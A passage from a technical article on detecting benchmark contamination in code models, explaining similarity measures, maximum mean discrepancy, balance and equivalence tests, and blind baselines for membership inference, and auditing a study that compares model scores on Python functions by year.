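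The simplest measures treat a program as a string. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. For example, turning `return a + b` into `return x + y` takes two substitutions in 12 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/12 ≈ 0.83. Riddell and colleagues instead normalise by the lengths of both strings.

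Jaccard similarity splits two programs into tokens, such as names and operators, and divides the number of distinct tokens that occur in both programs by the number that occur in either. It ignores token order. `return a + b` and `return x + y` share two of six distinct tokens, so their similarity is 0.33. The table compares `return a + b` with three other lines.

| Compared with | Same result for numbers? | Levenshtein | Jaccard |
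|---|---|---|---|
| `return x + y` | Yes, only the names differ | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| `return a - b` | No | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| `return sum((a, b))` | Yes | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Both measures give the highest score to the only line that computes something different. Jaccard similarity also can't distinguish `return a - b` from `return b - a`, because they contain the same tokens. Researchers therefore often compare sets of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Those two lines share no 2-grams.

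Computing Jaccard similarities between a benchmark and millions of files is slow, so researchers estimate them with MinHash. A hash function gives each token a number that looks random, and MinHash keeps the smallest number in each program. Two programs have the same smallest number if the token with the smallest number across both programs occurs in each, and the chance of that equals their Jaccard similarity. Researchers repeat this with many hash functions and use the fraction of matches as the estimate. With 100 hash functions, the standard error is about 0.05 for a similarity of 0.7. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) reduces the number of comparisons by splitting the 100 numbers into bands and comparing only programs that match on every number in at least one band. With 20 bands of five numbers, LSH finds about 97% of pairs with a similarity of 0.7 but only 5% of pairs with a similarity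 of 0.3.

### Comparing structure

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, designed a measure for comparing a model's answer with a reference solution. It extends BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of the answer's n-grams also occur in the reference and penalises short answers. CodeBLEU is a weighted average of four parts:

1. ordinary BLEU;
2. BLEU on single tokens, in which keywords such as `return` count five times as much as other tokens;
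3. the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the answer, ignoring names;
4. the share of the reference's data-flow links that also occur in the answer, where each link records which variable a value comes from.

In one of the paper's examples, the answer has a wrong data type, an undeclared variable, a differently written constant and a missing bracket. The four parts of its score are 75.43, 74.91, 61.90 (13 of 21 subtrees) and 66.67 (2 of 3 links), which average 69.73. In another example, the answer only renames a variable. The first two parts of its score are 75.71 and 76.46, the other two are 100, and the average is 88.04.

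The data-flow part detects some errors that the other parts miss. Ren and colleagues compare two versions of a function for calculating a mean, one of which returns the wrong variable. BLEU is 95.47 and the syntax match is 100, but the data flow differs. However, the links record where values come from, not what the program does with them, so `a + b` and `a - b` have identical links. CodeBLEU is also asymmetric, because parts 3 and 4 divide by the counts in the reference. Neither program is the reference when researchers compare two groups, so they should average the scores from both directions.

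BLEU also overstates the similarity of unrelated programs, because programs in the same language share many n-grams. For example, `for i in range(n):` and `for i in range(k):` share five of their seven 2-grams (71%), all from the standard way of writing a loop in Python. *CrystalBLEU* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2022) corrects for this by ignoring the most common n-grams, typically the top 500. If the five shared 2-grams are among them, each line has only two left, and none match. This correction doesn't help with renamed variables.

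Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in student programs, does. It converts each program into a syntax tree, replaces the names with generic symbols and counts matching runs of symbols. Riddell and colleagues used Dolos for the syntax-tree score that they call semantic. They give two examples from their search of The Stack that show why they combined it with Levenshtein similarity:

- The reference solution for an MBPP item finds the smallest number of squares that add up to a given number. The Stack contains nearly the same function, but commented out. The pair scores 91 out of 100 on Levenshtein similarity and 0 on Dolos, because a parser discards comments.
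- Another MBPP solution checks whether all elements of a list are different. The matching function in The Stack has the same structure but is called `is_simple`, works on a graph and returns 1.0 or 0.0 instead of true or false. This pair scores 79 on Levenshtein similarity and 93 on Dolos.

For contamination, the commented-out copy matters as much as a working one, because language models train on comments too.

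### Comparing meaning with embeddings

None of these measures reliably detects that `return a + b` and `return sum((a, b))` do the same thing, but embeddings sometimes can. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and is trained to give texts with related meanings similar vectors. Researchers usually compare vectors by cosine similarity, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. For example, the two-dimensional vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

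A high cosine similarity may only mean that two programs are about the same topic. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) measured how often close matches between training data and benchmark items were duplicates in content. The study used the public training data of Olmo 3, embedding a 1% random sample of the text from the main training stage and all the data from later stages. A language model then judged whether close matches were duplicates. Almost none of the sampled pairs with the lowest similarities were duplicates, compared with 60–85% of those above 0.8. These figures are for one embedding model. Another may give unrelated programs a similarity of 0.8, so researchers need to check a sample of pairs before choosing a threshold.

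### Why the average over all pairs says so little

Suppose two groups have 384 items each. A researcher who compares every item in one group with every item in the other gets 384 × 384 = 147,456 pairs. Say that they have an average similarity of 0.20, close to the 0.18 to 0.20 that Cao and colleagues report among their yearly groups. Now suppose that 50 items in one group are exact copies of different items in the other. If the remaining pairs stay at 0.20, the average rises by

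50 × (1 − 0.20) / 147,456 = 0.00027

to 0.2003. The copies make up 13% of each group, but nobody would notice them in the average.

To find copies, researchers should identify each item's nearest neighbour, the most similar item in the other group, and record how similar the two are. Here, 50 items would have a nearest neighbour with a similarity of 1.00. Researchers can then report how many items have a similarity above a threshold and inspect those pairs by hand. A larger group offers more chances of a close match, so these scores need a baseline, such as each item's similarity to its nearest neighbour among about as many other items from its own group.

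A varied benchmark has a low average similarity even to itself, so a low average similarity between groups doesn't show that their content differs. To find out whether the mix of tasks differs, researchers have to compare the similarity between the groups with the similarity within each group.

Comparing two groups of code cannot show whether a model has seen either of them, because the training data could contain a copy of every item in both groups even if the groups have nothing in common. To measure exposure, researchers have to search the training data.

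### Comparing similarity within and between groups

Write S(A,B) for the average similarity between an item in group A and an item in group B, and S(A,A) and S(B,B) for the averages within the groups. The useful quantity is

S(A,A) + S(B,B) − 2S(A,B)

To see why, suppose that the similarity of two programs is the inner product of two vectors, s(x, y) = φ(x) · φ(y), where φ turns a program into a vector. Let m_A and m_B be the average vectors of the two groups. Averaging an inner product over all pairs gives the inner product of the averages, so S(A,B) = m_A · m_B, S(A,A) = m_A · m_A and S(B,B) = m_B · m_B. Therefore

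S(A,A) + S(B,B) − 2S(A,B) = (m_A − m_B) · (m_A − m_B) = |m_A − m_B|²

which is the squared distance between the centres of the groups. It is zero if the centres coincide and positive otherwise.

For example, suppose that the average similarity is 0.4 between two string-processing tasks or two graph tasks, and 0.1 between a string task and a graph task. In one comparison, half the tasks in each group are string tasks. In the other, 75% of the tasks in group A and 25% of those in group B are string tasks.

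| Comparison | S(A,A) | S(B,B) | S(A,B) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| Different mix | 0.2875 | 0.2875 | 0.2125 | 0.15 |

The average similarity between the groups is low in both rows and differs by less than 0.04, but the squared distance clearly distinguishes the two rows. A difference in mix of this size produced the 20-point false alarm in the earlier example of simple and complex items.

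The square root of this quantity is called the maximum mean discrepancy. In 2007, Gretton and colleagues used it in a kernel two-sample test, which decides whether two samples come from the same distribution. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) writes the estimate in the same form, as the sum of the two within-sample averages minus twice the between-sample average.

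The within-group averages should leave out each item's similarity to itself, which is always 1. In a group of 384 items with an average similarity of 0.20, including these self-pairs raises S(A,A) by 0.8/384, or about 0.002. Two random samples from the same source would then seem to differ by about 0.004. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High Dimensions* (2014) explains that leaving out the self-pairs makes the estimate unbiased. The estimate can then be slightly negative by chance.

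The derivation works only if the similarity measure is an inner product of vectors, which is called a positive-definite kernel. An equivalent condition is that, for any programs x₁, x₂, … and any numbers c₁, c₂, …, the sum of cᵢcⱼs(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j is never negative. Cosine similarity meets this condition because it is the inner product of the embeddings after scaling them to length 1. Jaccard similarity also meets it, which follows from MinHash. For a single hash function, let the similarity of two programs be 1 if their smallest hash values match and 0 otherwise. This is the inner product of two vectors, each with a 1 in the position of its program's smallest hash value and 0 elsewhere. Averaging over all hash functions gives the Jaccard similarity, and an average of positive-definite kernels is also positive-definite.

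Levenshtein similarity, divided by the longer length as above, does not have this property. Let group A contain the strings "ab" and "ba", and group B the strings "a", "aba" and "bb". With self-pairs included, S(A,A) is 0.500, S(B,B) is 0.481 and S(A,B) is 0.556. The "squared distance" is then −0.13, but a real squared distance cannot be negative. CodeBLEU also lacks the property because it is asymmetric. Taking the higher of two scores, as Riddell and colleagues do, can produce a measure without the property even if both scores are kernels. Researchers can still calculate the difference for these measures, but a value of zero no longer means that the centres coincide.

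Even with a proper kernel, the comparison detects only differences that the similarity measure captures. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes that the discrepancy can be zero for two different distributions unless the kernel is characteristic. Jaccard similarity on sets of tokens is not characteristic for programs. The flat and nested functions used earlier to illustrate cognitive complexity contain the same tokens apart from the function's name. A group of flat functions and a group of their nested versions would therefore look almost identical, although the nested ones might be much harder for a model.

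### Searching the training data

To measure exposure, Riddell and colleagues searched the Python files of The Stack and the GitHub part of the Pile, an older public training set. For each reference solution, they moved a window as long as the solution through the files, calculated the Levenshtein similarity at every position and kept the 500 best matches. They ran Dolos only on those 500, because running it on everything would have taken too much computation. Each match's final score is the higher of its Levenshtein and Dolos scores.

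Dolos can recognise a copy with new names, but the search applies it only to the 500 programs with the most similar text. The search therefore misses renamed copies whose text has changed too much, and it will usually miss solutions that do the same job in a different way. The cut-off seems reasonable for close copies, because for 95% of MBPP items the 500th match in The Stack had a Levenshtein score below 72, and Riddell and colleagues judged programs scoring about 70 to be no longer similar.

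False positives are a bigger problem for short programs because few different syntax trees are possible. Dolos ignores names and, judging by the matches, operators and numbers too. One MBPP solution returns the last digit of a number, `n % 10`, and has a "perfect" match in `b << 1`, which doubles a number by shifting its bits. A HumanEval solution that multiplies the last digits of two numbers, `abs(a % 10) * abs(b % 10)`, matches a line that checks which of two distances is smaller. Other perfect matches are genuine copies, including a recursive function with the same name as the reference. Riddell and colleagues acknowledge the false positives but don't estimate how many of the 104 MBPP items they count as seen in The Stack are affected.

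They also checked whether the length of a solution affects its similarity score. Changing a few characters lowers the score of a short program much more than that of a long one, so the "similar" items might have been the long ones. They plotted each MBPP solution's length against its best similarity score in The Stack, marked which items the model solved, and saw no correlation between length and either similarity or success. This is some evidence against length as a confound, but they judged the plot by eye and report no coefficient. Two opposite effects can also offset each other in such a plot, because edits lower Levenshtein similarity more for short programs, while Dolos gives short programs more false matches. A better check would compare the length and complexity of the most and least similar tenths of the items, since the 50-point difference in accuracy was between those groups.

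Nearest-neighbour scores also depend on how much data researchers search. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) applied the Levenshtein part of the method to their own training sets, which total about 62,000 examples. Only 0.1–1.7% of the correct or better programs in their benchmark, depending on the training set, had a match that scored above 80. They compare this with the 50.8% of MBPP and 63.4% of HumanEval that Riddell and colleagues found above 80 in The Stack, and conclude that their data is almost free of contamination.

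But The Stack is much larger. If one unrelated program in a million scored above 80 by chance, an item would have a 6% chance of such a match among 62,000 programs and would almost certainly have one among 12 million. Liu and colleagues show a chance match with a score of 80 between a function that checks whether a word has an even number of letters and one that checks whether a dictionary is empty.

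### Confirming matches by hand

In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) had people check the matches for false positives. They compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with the Python, Java and C/C++ files in StarCoder's training data, which comes from The Stack. They used MinHash and LSH to find pairs with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7 on 2-grams. Two annotators then labelled each pair as unrelated, related, equivalent or an exact copy, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators confirmed only 1,950 of the 6,691 pairs (29%) as duplicates. LessLeak-Bench is also the name of the benchmark collection with the leaked items removed.

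Their results differ enormously from those of Riddell and colleagues, although both searched versions of the same Python data:

| Benchmark | Riddell and colleagues: "seen" | Zhou and colleagues: leaked |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 20.8% (104 of 500) | 0.4% (4 of 974) |
| HumanEval | 18.9% (31 of 164) | 1.8% (3 of 164) |

False positives explain part of the difference, but Zhou and colleagues probably also missed many copies. They compared benchmark items with whole files, and Jaccard similarity is low when two texts differ greatly in size. If an item with 40 distinct 2-grams appears word for word in a file with 400, the similarity is only 40/400 = 0.1. To reach a threshold of 0.7, the file could have at most 57 distinct 2-grams. The true share of copied MBPP items therefore probably lies between the two figures.

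One headline result from Zhou and colleagues is also wrong. They report that 10.8% of APPS, a collection of programming problems, leaked, but their count is 108 of 10,000 items, or 1.1%. They also present StarCoder-7B's results on the APPS test items as evidence that leakage inflates scores. Its pass@1 was 4.4% on leaked items and 0.9% on the others, but the 4.4% could reflect as few as six correct answers in 135 attempts at 45 leaked items. The comparison doesn't separate APPS's three difficulty levels either, so the leaked items may have been easier.

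Containment avoids the problem with file size by dividing the number of shared n-grams by the number in the benchmark item alone, so a complete copy scores 1 however long the file is. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) used it to compare LiveCodeBench problems with about 202,000 synthetic training problems. No training problem contained more than 7% of any LiveCodeBench problem's 13-token n-grams, and the highest cosine similarity between embeddings was 0.87. *X-Coder* concludes that there are no near-duplicates. The n-gram result makes copied wording unlikely, but a training problem could still describe the same task as a LiveCodeBench problem in different words, and the paper doesn't report how often problems with a cosine similarity of 0.87 are duplicates under its embedding model.

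Spiesberger and colleagues looked for that kind of duplicate. For each benchmark item, they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five training datasets and asked a language model whether learning to solve the match would be enough to solve the item. This definition is broader than copying because it includes more general versions of a task. By this definition, every MBPP item and 76% of problems from the contest site Codeforces have at least one duplicate. Standard filters would have caught almost none of the MBPP duplicates. MinHash, clone detection and CodeBLEU together remove 0.21% of the pairs, and all the filters they tried together remove 0.57%. Checking only the nearest neighbour isn't enough either, because it is a duplicate for just 28.4% of the Codeforces problems.

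They describe their figures as lower bounds because the judge misses some duplicates. But false alarms inflate the figures, and checking more candidates per item makes a false alarm more likely. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of non-duplicates, and its errors were independent, an item with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would still have a 63% chance of being flagged. In a manual check, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5%. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which must have removed some of these errors, but the 76% could still be too high. The result for MBPP is more believable because its tasks are so common.

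Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether training on texts that are similar to benchmark items, but not duplicates, helps a model. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in prose, training on duplicates of half the items raised accuracy by about 20 points, while training on the most similar non-duplicates barely changed it. High embedding similarity alone is therefore weak evidence that exposure raised a score. They also found that easier Codeforces problems are more likely to have a duplicate in the training data, so a group of problems classed as exposed because they have duplicates will tend to be easier regardless of exposure.

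## Testing whether two groups match

Complexity metrics and similarity measures describe programs, but they don't show on their own whether an exposed group and a clean group are equally hard. Researchers also need a balance check, which compares the groups on the properties that could affect the score. The groups can differ as long as the differences are too small to explain the score gap, so a useful check estimates how many points each difference could change the score.

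### Comparing whole distributions

Researchers should first list the properties that could affect performance, preferably before seeing any scores. For code, the list should include the length, cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth of the reference solutions, the libraries they call, and the mix of tasks. Comparing similarity within and between groups can reveal differences in that mix. The list should also include properties outside the solution, such as the clarity of the task description, the strictness of the tests and the amount of surrounding code the model receives. How researchers selected the items matters too. If one group comes only from popular repositories and the other from all of GitHub, the list should include popularity.

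For each numerical property, the standardised mean difference between groups A and B is

d = (mean of A − mean of B) / √((s_A² + s_B²) / 2)

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations. If cyclomatic complexity averages 4.5 in one group and 4.0 in the other, with a standard deviation of 4 in both, d is 0.125. Many researchers treat values above 0.1 as a warning. The variance ratio, s_A² / s_B², shows whether one group is more spread out, and a common rule accepts ratios between 0.5 and 2.

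As the output-prediction results showed, matching the groups' average complexity isn't enough unless the score falls in a straight line as complexity rises. Suppose one model passes 95% of items with a complexity of 2, 65% of those with 12 and 35% of those with 22, while another passes 95%, 80% and 10%. Matching averages would be enough for the first model, which loses a steady 3 points per unit of complexity, but not for the second, whose score falls faster among the more complex items. The tails need particular attention because complexity is skewed, with many simple programs and a few very complex ones, and a strong model's failures may be concentrated among the most complex.

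| Group | Complexity 2 | Complexity 12 | Complexity 22 | Mean | Median | Score, steady decline | Score, late decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0% | 4 | 2 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| B | 90% | 0% | 10% | 4 | 2 | 89.0% | 86.5% |

The means and medians match and d is 0, yet the model with the late decline has a gap of 5.5 points. The variances are 16 and 36, so the variance ratio would indicate a mismatch, but it can't show where the groups differ. Researchers should plot the full distributions and compare the upper percentiles. The top 5% of a group of 384 is only 19 items, which is too few for reliable statistics, but researchers can read them all.

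### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A significance test can rule out a difference of zero, but failing to rule it out doesn't show that the groups are equal. In the example with averages of 4.5 and 4.0, suppose each group has 384 items and a standard deviation of 4. The standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/384), or 0.29, and the p-value is 0.08. A researcher could truthfully report no significant difference in complexity. But if the pass rate falls 3 points per unit of complexity, the observed difference of 0.5 still accounts for about 1.5 points of the score gap.

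The test also makes groups look better matched when samples are small, because a difference is then less likely to be significant. With a million functions in each group, a difference of 0.02 would be highly significant even though it corresponds to only 0.06 points.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the groups match. It takes four steps:

1. Decide how much of the score gap a difference in complexity may explain, say 1.5 points.
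2. Estimate how much the score changes per unit of complexity, using clean items so that exposure can't affect the estimate. Here it is 3 points.
3. Divide the first number by the second to get the margin, 0.5 units.
4. Calculate the 90% confidence interval for the difference in average complexity. The groups pass if the whole interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

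With 384 items per group and a standard deviation of 4, the interval extends 0.475 units either side of the observed difference, so the groups pass only if that difference is smaller than 0.025. Two samples from sources with the same average complexity would pass only 7% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 1,100 items per group. Failing the test may therefore mean only that there are too few items to tell whether the groups match.

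The confidence interval is relevant if the conclusion is about all the older and newer code that the items came from. For the items themselves, the difference in complexity is known exactly, and only its effect on the score is uncertain. That effect varies between models, so researchers have to set a separate margin for each one. In the output-prediction study by Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's accuracy fell by 13.5 points from the Low to the Medium band. Between the midpoints of those bands, the drop is about 4.5 points per unit of complexity, which would shrink the margin to 0.33.

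### How many items a comparison needs

Two perfectly matched groups will still differ in score by chance. Cao and colleagues sampled 384 functions from each year because that is enough to estimate a single percentage to within 5 points with 95% confidence:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384

A score gap has a larger margin of error because it includes the sampling error of both groups. If the model passes about 35% of the items, as several of the models in their study did, the 95% margin on the difference is

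1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 384) = 0.067

or 6.7 points. With 164 items per group, the size of HumanEval, it is 10.3 points.

To detect a true difference of 3 points with 80% power, meaning that the test finds it four times out of five, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.03² ≈ 3,960

items. With 384 per group, the chance of detecting it is only about 14%, and the true difference would have to be 9.6 points for the chance to reach 80%. A study of this size can reveal heavy contamination, but it will usually miss an effect of a few points.

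Generating more answers per item or testing more models usually helps little, because the sample of items stays the same. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. Functions from the same repository often resemble one another, so 384 functions from 50 repositories carry less information than 384 functions that each come from a different repository.

### Training a classifier to tell the groups apart

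A list of properties to compare can leave out the one that matters. A classifier test covers a broader range of differences. Researchers label each item by its group, train a classifier on most of the items and use it to predict the group of the rest. They give the classifier only the items, and nothing from the language model under study. Training a language model on a file does not change the file, so the classifier can do better than chance only if the groups differ in something other than exposure.

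AUROC is a convenient measure of the classifier's success here too, with 0.5 meaning it is guessing. If the classifier rates each of the 384 items in both groups without having trained on that item, chance alone will typically produce an AUROC between about 0.46 and 0.54.

The test revealed a serious flaw in research on membership inference, the task of telling from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Many methods rely on how well the model predicts the text. To evaluate these methods, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). For non-members, they often used texts from after the model's cut-off date, the same split used to compare benchmark scores by date.

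In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues compared this approach with a random split. They used the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a dataset with a published test set from the same sources. On Wikipedia articles, the best of five methods reached an AUROC of 0.579 for the largest model. When they replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 on, over three years after the members, the same method reached 0.796. The methods were largely detecting the age of the text. A threshold that misclassified 10% of these newer articles as members also misclassified 23–35% of non-members from the members' own period, depending on the method.

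Their results for scientific papers show how a check on one property can fail. Papers from August 2020, just after the cut-off, shared 22.7% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, and papers from June 2023 shared almost as many, 20.5%. Yet AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.795 between the two dates, perhaps because research topics had changed.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate members from non-members without using any language model. On all eight datasets, these blind baselines beat the best published results of methods that used one. The largest difference was on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia texts from before 2017 and after 2022. At a threshold that wrongly accepted 5% of non-members, the best published method found 43.2% of the members. Checking the latest date mentioned in each text found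 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts found 94.7%.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, independently ran a similar test on six datasets and got AUROCs from 0.60 to almost 1. Groups closer together in time were harder to tell apart. For scientific papers, AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.53 when they compared only the month before a model's cut-off with the month after. Membership inference then did hardly better than guessing. But even adjacent months differ. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely to contain the term "GPT-4" as papers from February.

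A classifier can also succeed for the wrong reason if related items appear in both its training and test data. On a dataset of book excerpts, Das and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.914, which fell to 0.803 when they kept each author's books together on one side of the split. For code, researchers should keep all samples from the same repository on one side.

### Results for code

In Duan and colleagues' experiments, membership inference seemed to work much better on code from GitHub than on other text, even though the non-members came from the same period as the members. The reason was probably how the researchers had cleaned the data. Code is so repetitive that, on average, 76.9% of a non-member's seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data. To get clearer non-members, the researchers removed files with too much overlap, and the files that remained were unusual, including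 one that consisted largely of Burmese text.

Meeus and colleagues ran their word-count classifier on the same datasets. The table compares the classifier with the best method that had access to the largest Pythia model.

| GitHub non-members | AUROC, word counts only | AUROC, best method using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.507 | not reported |
| Without files that share over 80% of 13-word sequences | 0.679 | 0.690 |
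| Without files that share over 20% of 7-word sequences | 0.860 | 0.908 |

In the random split, the classifier could not tell the two groups apart. After filtering, it distinguished them nearly as well as the method that used the model. Researchers can introduce a similar difference when they filter a clean group to remove everything that resembles the training data. This reduces the risk of exposure but also removes ordinary code, and the remaining items may be harder.

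In *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested nine detection methods on functions in Python, Java and C++, and later added non-members from 2025 and 2026. One experiment shows the effect of time directly, because they kept the same eight models and the same 600 members and changed only the non-members. The average AUROC of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 0.578 with the original non-members from 2024 onwards, 0.629 with code from late 2025 and 0.738 with code from 2026. The models can't have memorised the members any better in the later comparisons, so the increase must come from the newer code. Some of the increase may come from how they chose non-members, because they looked for functions that call new library features.

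ReCaLL did best on Li and colleagues' original benchmark, with an average AUROC of 0.796, while most other methods scored around 0.6. It measures how a model's predictions change when known non-members are placed at the start of the prompt. But Li and colleagues found that the 12 non-members they used in the prompt shared sequences of four or more tokens with the other non-members and none with the members. ReCaLL may therefore have been detecting newer code rather than code the model had memorised.

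In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) trained many reference models to run one of the strongest known membership inference attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. Its AUROC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, so a much higher AUROC on groups split by date is a reason to run a blind baseline.

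Researchers who control training can avoid the problem. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, fine-tuned models on a random half of each benchmark and kept the other half as non-members, so the two halves differ only by chance. Removing the time gap without randomising can introduce a new difference. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) took news articles from a single month as members and had a language model rewrite them to produce non-members. Both groups cover the same events, but a classifier may recognise the rewriting model's style.

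A classifier's failure to tell the groups apart doesn't prove that the comparison is good either. Meeus and colleagues point out that a stronger classifier might find differences that word counts miss. Groups of code may also look alike because new files contain copied code, and *SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) rejects splitting code by date for this reason. Groups that match because of copying are equally hard, but the supposedly clean group contains code the model has already seen.

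### Which differences matter

One objection to the classifier test is that it will always find some difference between the groups. Code from different years differs in library names, version numbers and formatting style, and a good classifier will pick these up. Many of these differences are harmless. For example, on a dataset of Project Gutenberg books, Das and colleagues' blind baseline used a change in the site's links from .htm to .html addresses, which doesn't affect how hard a book is to predict.

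The objection is correct, so AUROC can't measure confounding. A difference between the groups distorts the score gap only if it also predicts the score. Suppose that 30% of the items in the clean group call a library released after the model's cut-off date, and none in the exposed group do. A classifier that looks only for the library's name has an AUROC of 0.65, regardless of how well the model does on those items. If the model solves 35% of clean items whether or not they call the library, the difference adds nothing to the score gap. If it solves 35% of the clean items that don't call the library and 25% of those that do, the difference adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 points.

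Two groups can also differ enough to distort a comparison even when the AUROC is low. If 6% of the clean items are nearly impossible and the groups are otherwise identical, even a perfect detector of those items tells the groups apart with an AUROC of only 0.53. If the model solves 60% of the other items, the nearly impossible ones lower its score on the clean group by 3.6 points.

Researchers can test whether a difference between the groups affects scores by using only the clean items, where exposure can't explain the result. For a single property, such as the new library, they compare the scores of clean items with and without it. To cover everything the classifier has found, they can check whether the model more often solves the clean items that the classifier mistakes for exposed ones than the other clean items. If it does, the features that separate the groups also predict difficulty,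 and the researchers need to adjust for them or choose different items.

This check has limited precision too. In a clean group of 384 items, about 115 would call the new library. At a pass rate near 35%, the 95% margin of error on the difference in pass rate between items with and without the library is about 10 points, so the library's contribution to the score gap is uncertain by about ±3 points. Finding no difference in a sample of this size would not rule out the 3-point effect in the example.

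## An audit of one comparison: Python functions from 2018 to 2023

In *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, Cao and colleagues state the matched-difficulty assumption and check it by measuring code complexity and similarity before they compare scores. They report enough numbers for readers to redo much of the analysis. The eight models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The dblp bibliography lists the study only as a 2024 preprint, and the numbers below come from that version.

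### The design

Cao and colleagues sampled 384 Python functions for each year from 2018 to 2023, and later added a group written after October 2023, by which time every model's training data had ended. Functions from before April 2022 come from The Stack, and newer ones come from 15,743 GitHub repositories. They left out functions shorter than three lines and functions defined inside classes or other functions. The sampled functions average about 16 lines.

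Cao and colleagues removed the last statement of each function and asked the models to supply it. In the `count_positive` example used earlier, the prompt would include everything except `return count`. An answer is correct only if it matches the original statement exactly, except when the statement has free content, such as `print`, where any print statement is enough. They ran no tests, so pass@1 here is the share of functions whose last statement the model reproduced.

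They compared the older functions with three possible kinds of clean data:

- functions from after a model's cut-off date;
- functions from two curated benchmarks, HumanEval and CoderEval;
- the 2021 functions after one of five refactorings, which are rewrites that leave a program's behaviour unchanged.

The refactorings swap the branches of an if-statement, change the type of a loop, replace names with synonyms, add unused parameters, or add decorators that measure running time and memory use.

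There is direct evidence that at least one model was exposed to the older functions. A follow-up paper, *CODECLEANER* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), sampled 384 Python functions from 2021 in The Stack and compared them with the part of The Stack used to train StarCoder. In the median function, 92% of the characters belonged to 50-grams that also occur in that training data.

### The balance check

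Cao and colleagues measured the cyclomatic and cognitive complexity of each group. They describe the averages as generally similar, with a slight upward trend that peaks in 2023, and conclude that this validates the assumption. But they ran no formal test and set no limit on how large a difference they would accept. They also didn't estimate how much complexity affects the score on their task, so we can't tell how many points the differences in complexity might account for.

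The average Levenshtein similarity between groups is 0.18 to 0.20, and the average Jaccard similarity is 0.05 to 0.06. Cao and colleagues compare the Jaccard figures with the 0.85 threshold used to remove duplicates from The Stack, and conclude that the groups overlap very little. But that threshold applies to individual pairs, and the average over all pairs can be low even when dozens of them are copies. Low overlap also wouldn't show that the groups are equally difficult.

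The CodeBLEU averages are so low that they suggest a calculation error. They run from 0.000018 to 0.009587, a 500-fold range, while the other two measures barely vary. If the four parts of CodeBLEU have equal weight, an average of 0.0096 means that the syntax part can't average more than 0.038. That is hard to believe for Python functions, which share many small pieces of syntax even when they do unrelated things.

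### Scores on newer code

The table gives pass@1 in percent for each model and group, with the cut-off dates that Cao and colleagues list. The last row is the average over the eight models.

| Model | Cut-off date | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | After Oct 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | Mar 2022 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 27.3 | 34.1 | 33.9 |
| StarChat | Apr 2023 | 37.2 | 34.4 | 35.7 | 38.5 | 32.6 | 39.3 | 41.9 |
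| WizardCoder | Mar 2023 | 38.5 | 34.9 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 |
| CodeLlama | Jan 2023 | 37.0 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 33.6 | 38.0 | 43.2 |
| Phind | Aug 2023 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 44.0 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 46.4 |
| ChatGLM2 | May 2022 | 22.7 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 27.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Sep 2021 | 32.3 | 30.2 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 28.1 | 34.1 | 37.5 |
| GitHub Copilot | Apr 2023 | 48.4 | 49.0 | 48.7 | 53.4 | 44.8 | 50.5 | 56.0 |
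| Average | | 36.0 | 35.2 | 36.1 | 37.2 | 32.7 | 37.3 | 41.3 |

Scores don't fall consistently after the cut-off dates, and Cao and colleagues conclude that models don't necessarily do worse on recent code and may do better.

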